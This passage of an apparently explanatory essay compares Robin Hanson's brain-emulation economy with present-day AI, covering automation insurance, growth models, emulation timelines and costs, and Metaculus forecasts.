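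People who own only their ability to work are therefore exposed in both scenarios. *Robots took most jobs insurance* sets out Hanson's proposal for protecting them. A financial firm buys a mixed fund of shares, bonds and property and splits it into two claims. One pays out the fund if most people lose their jobs to machines by an agreed date, for example if the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. The other pays out the fund otherwise. Exactly one claim will pay, so together they are worth as much as the fund, and the firm takes no risk. If investors pay $95 for the second claim on a $100 fund, a worker can buy the first for $5 and receive the whole fund if the jobs disappear.

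The insurance avoids a common weakness because the assets to pay claims exist from the start. But a worker would get nothing if the same job losses took fifteen years, or if people kept their jobs at much lower pay, as Restrepo's model allows.

### Short-lived copies, shared training and growth

Hanson expected spurs to do most em work, and AI is already routinely used in a similar way. A company can start many copies of a model from the same saved state, give each a task and end them when they finish. AI doesn't need rest, so ending a copy early doesn't save rest time as it would with an em. But what a copy learns about a customer or a tool is still lost when it ends, unless it leaves notes or the company uses its experience in later training.

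The economics of training also carry over to AI. If a model costs $1 billion to train and its copies do a billion hours of work, training adds $1 to the cost of each hour. But an em has the skills of one person, so Hanson expected around a thousand clans with different specialities. A single AI model can learn law, medicine and programming in the same training run, so a few companies could supply most of the market. Competition among many clans keeps em wages near the cost of hardware. With only a few AI suppliers, customers might pay well above running cost, and the profits would go to the companies.

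Very fast growth is the least certain of these conclusions. In Restrepo's model, output grows at the same rate as computing, or faster if AI also does scientific research:

$$g_Y=g_Q\left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $g_Q$ is the growth rate of computing, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing doubles every two years and $\beta$ is 3, output grows by about 59% a year and doubles every 18 months. Hanson expects the economy to double every month in the em era, which would require computing to double about every 40 days.

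That would be extraordinary growth, but Restrepo's model doesn't rule it out, because he takes the growth of computing as given. Hanson's forecast is largely about how quickly factories can build more factories and computers. The bottlenecks that Caplan raised against the em economy, such as regulation and natural resources, would also slow an AI economy. Korinek and Suh find that a fixed supply of some essential material can eventually stop growth and push wages down. A model that Konrad Kording helped write, discussed on the podcast Justified Posteriors, divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector, and finds that output and wages level off however far AI advances.

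Forecasters seem to share some of this doubt. In October 2024, Metaculus users gave Caplan an 88% chance of winning a bet that world output will not rise more than 30% above its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. If output doubled every month, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year.

### What depends on human minds

Hanson's sociology applies much less well to AI, because he derived it from facts about people. Clans are a partial exception. Copies of one AI model have the same abilities and tend to make the same mistakes, so a company that tests a few copies learns something about all of them, as Shulman argued for ems. But Hanson expects clans to become units of finance, law and politics because their members remember the same childhood and trust one another more than family. AI copies won't necessarily care about each other just because they share software, and today the company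 that runs them handles their legal and financial affairs. Theft of a copy is a danger for both ems and AI models, though when an AI model is stolen, the immediate victim is its owner.

Hanson's prediction that ems will be religious doesn't carry over to AI models. It rests on a correlation between religion and productivity among humans, and on the way farming communities enforced conformity. An AI developer doesn't choose workers from a population of believers and unbelievers. A model may write fluently about religion because it learned from human writing, but that is no reason to expect it to be religious.

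Hanson expects ems to become mentally rigid after at most a few subjective centuries, then retire and live on their savings at very slow speeds. Developers usually retire an AI model because a better one replaces it. The model has no savings, and storing its file costs little whether or not anyone runs it again.

The arrival of AI before emulation removes one of Hanson's reasons for thinking that humans would be safe. Advanced AI systems might depend on the same courts and banks as humans, but they wouldn't have retirement to look forward to or human relatives to protect. People would have to rely on how developers had trained the systems and on keeping control of them.

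### Whether the window is closing for Koene

Koene warned that a rival intelligence might arrive first and leave people no further chance to make their minds substrate-independent. AI is arriving first, but so far it has not ended that chance. Work on emulation continues, and AI has made some of it much cheaper. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, recalls a 2023 report that put the cost of proofreading a mouse connectome at $7 billion to $21 billion and the whole job at up to 17 years. He now sees a path to mapping a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, thanks partly to AI that traces neurons.

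The window could still close in at least two ways. A superior AI might take control and have no interest in human projects, as Koene feared, or emulation might never attract enough money. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the field receives perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions.

Koene also hoped emulation would let people keep up with AI. An unmodified em that runs at up to five times human speed, on hardware that could support over a thousand AI copies, would not keep up. To do so, people would have to modify their minds extensively after uploading. Koene accepted this, but such changes make it harder to say that the result is still the person they wanted to preserve. His other aim, continuing a mind after the brain fails, doesn't require keeping up with AI, and AI progress may help with it.

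### Could advanced AI make emulation quick?

Some people expect advanced AI to deliver emulation almost at once. Clark (2025), in *Brain uploading by October 2028*, relayed a forecast in which uploading stops being science fiction by that date.

The 2026 post is more cautious but still expects a large acceleration. If superintelligent AI took over the intellectual work, researchers would still have to grow cells, prepare tissue and run microscopes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates the time for each stage:

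| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan, emulate and test at least one mouse | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months |
| Total, if the stages don't overlap | 7 to 20 months |

Learning how neurons change over hours and days is the most uncertain part. Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature before an experiment, and measuring a cell's molecules destroys it, so each cell can be measured only once. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many an emulation needs. According to the post, emulation could therefore follow human-level AI by several years, but probably not by several months.

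Schons doubts that AI will speed things up this much. The work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of them physical, and some require skills that take years in a laboratory to learn. For example, if physical work takes up 30% of a 25-year programme and AI makes everything else instant, the programme still takes seven and a half years. The two estimates differ partly because Schons considers AI help in a field much like today's, while the post assumes superintelligent AI and about $10 billion of equipment working in parallel. The post's shorter times also require almost everything to work on the first or second attempt.

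If AI could make emulation quick, it could also make it unnecessary for Hanson's purposes. In the post's comparison, a leading AI model writes a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an em would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, about a million times as much. Engineers might reduce the cost by training a smaller network to imitate the em. One estimate of the computing needed to match a brain's abilities is about a thousandth of what a detailed emulation needs. If engineers achieved that whole saving, an hour would cost $40, less than a professional's pay but still far more than the AI memo. An AI designed for office work doesn't have to copy the human brain, which evolved under tight biological limits and does much that has nothing to do with that work.

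I would be a mistake to conclude that nobody would want emulations.

Schons wants emulations as a tool for studying the brain and testing treatments. Someone who hopes to outlive their body wants an emulation of their own mind, which no other AI can replace.

### When emulation might arrive

Forecasts of the first human emulation differ by decades, partly because they concern different achievements.

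| Source | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Hanson | Cheap ems, perhaps within a century of 2016 |
| Sandberg | Median of 2064 |
| Metaculus | Median of November 2073, with a range from January 2042 to 2207 |
| Schons | Late 2040s on optimistic assumptions, or 20 to 50 years later |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* | Decades away without human-level AI; probably one to several years after it |

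In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Sandberg ran a calculation many times with different assumptions about technology and funding. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI* gives the resulting median. The Metaculus date comes from 173 forecasters who answered *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019).

Schons estimates that an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could take three to eight years and cost about $100 million. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one for tens of billions. He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it wouldn't preserve anyone's memories or personality. By the definition Hanson and Koene use, it would not be an emulation of a person, and copying an individual would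 come later still.

Forecasters are much more confident that AI will arrive before emulation than they are about the date. In October 2025, 434 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence* (2016) put the chance at 1%.

They also expect emulation to be expensive at first. In June 2026 the estimate in Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* was about $5,300 for each hour of subjective time, though the range ran from $90 to $236,000. That is about 26 times the $200 an hour that a senior professional costs, so employers would have little use for the first ems even without competition from AI. Someone who wanted to go on living as an emulation would need, for every subjective year:

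$$\$5{,}306\times8{,}760\text{ hours}\approx\$46\text{ million}$$
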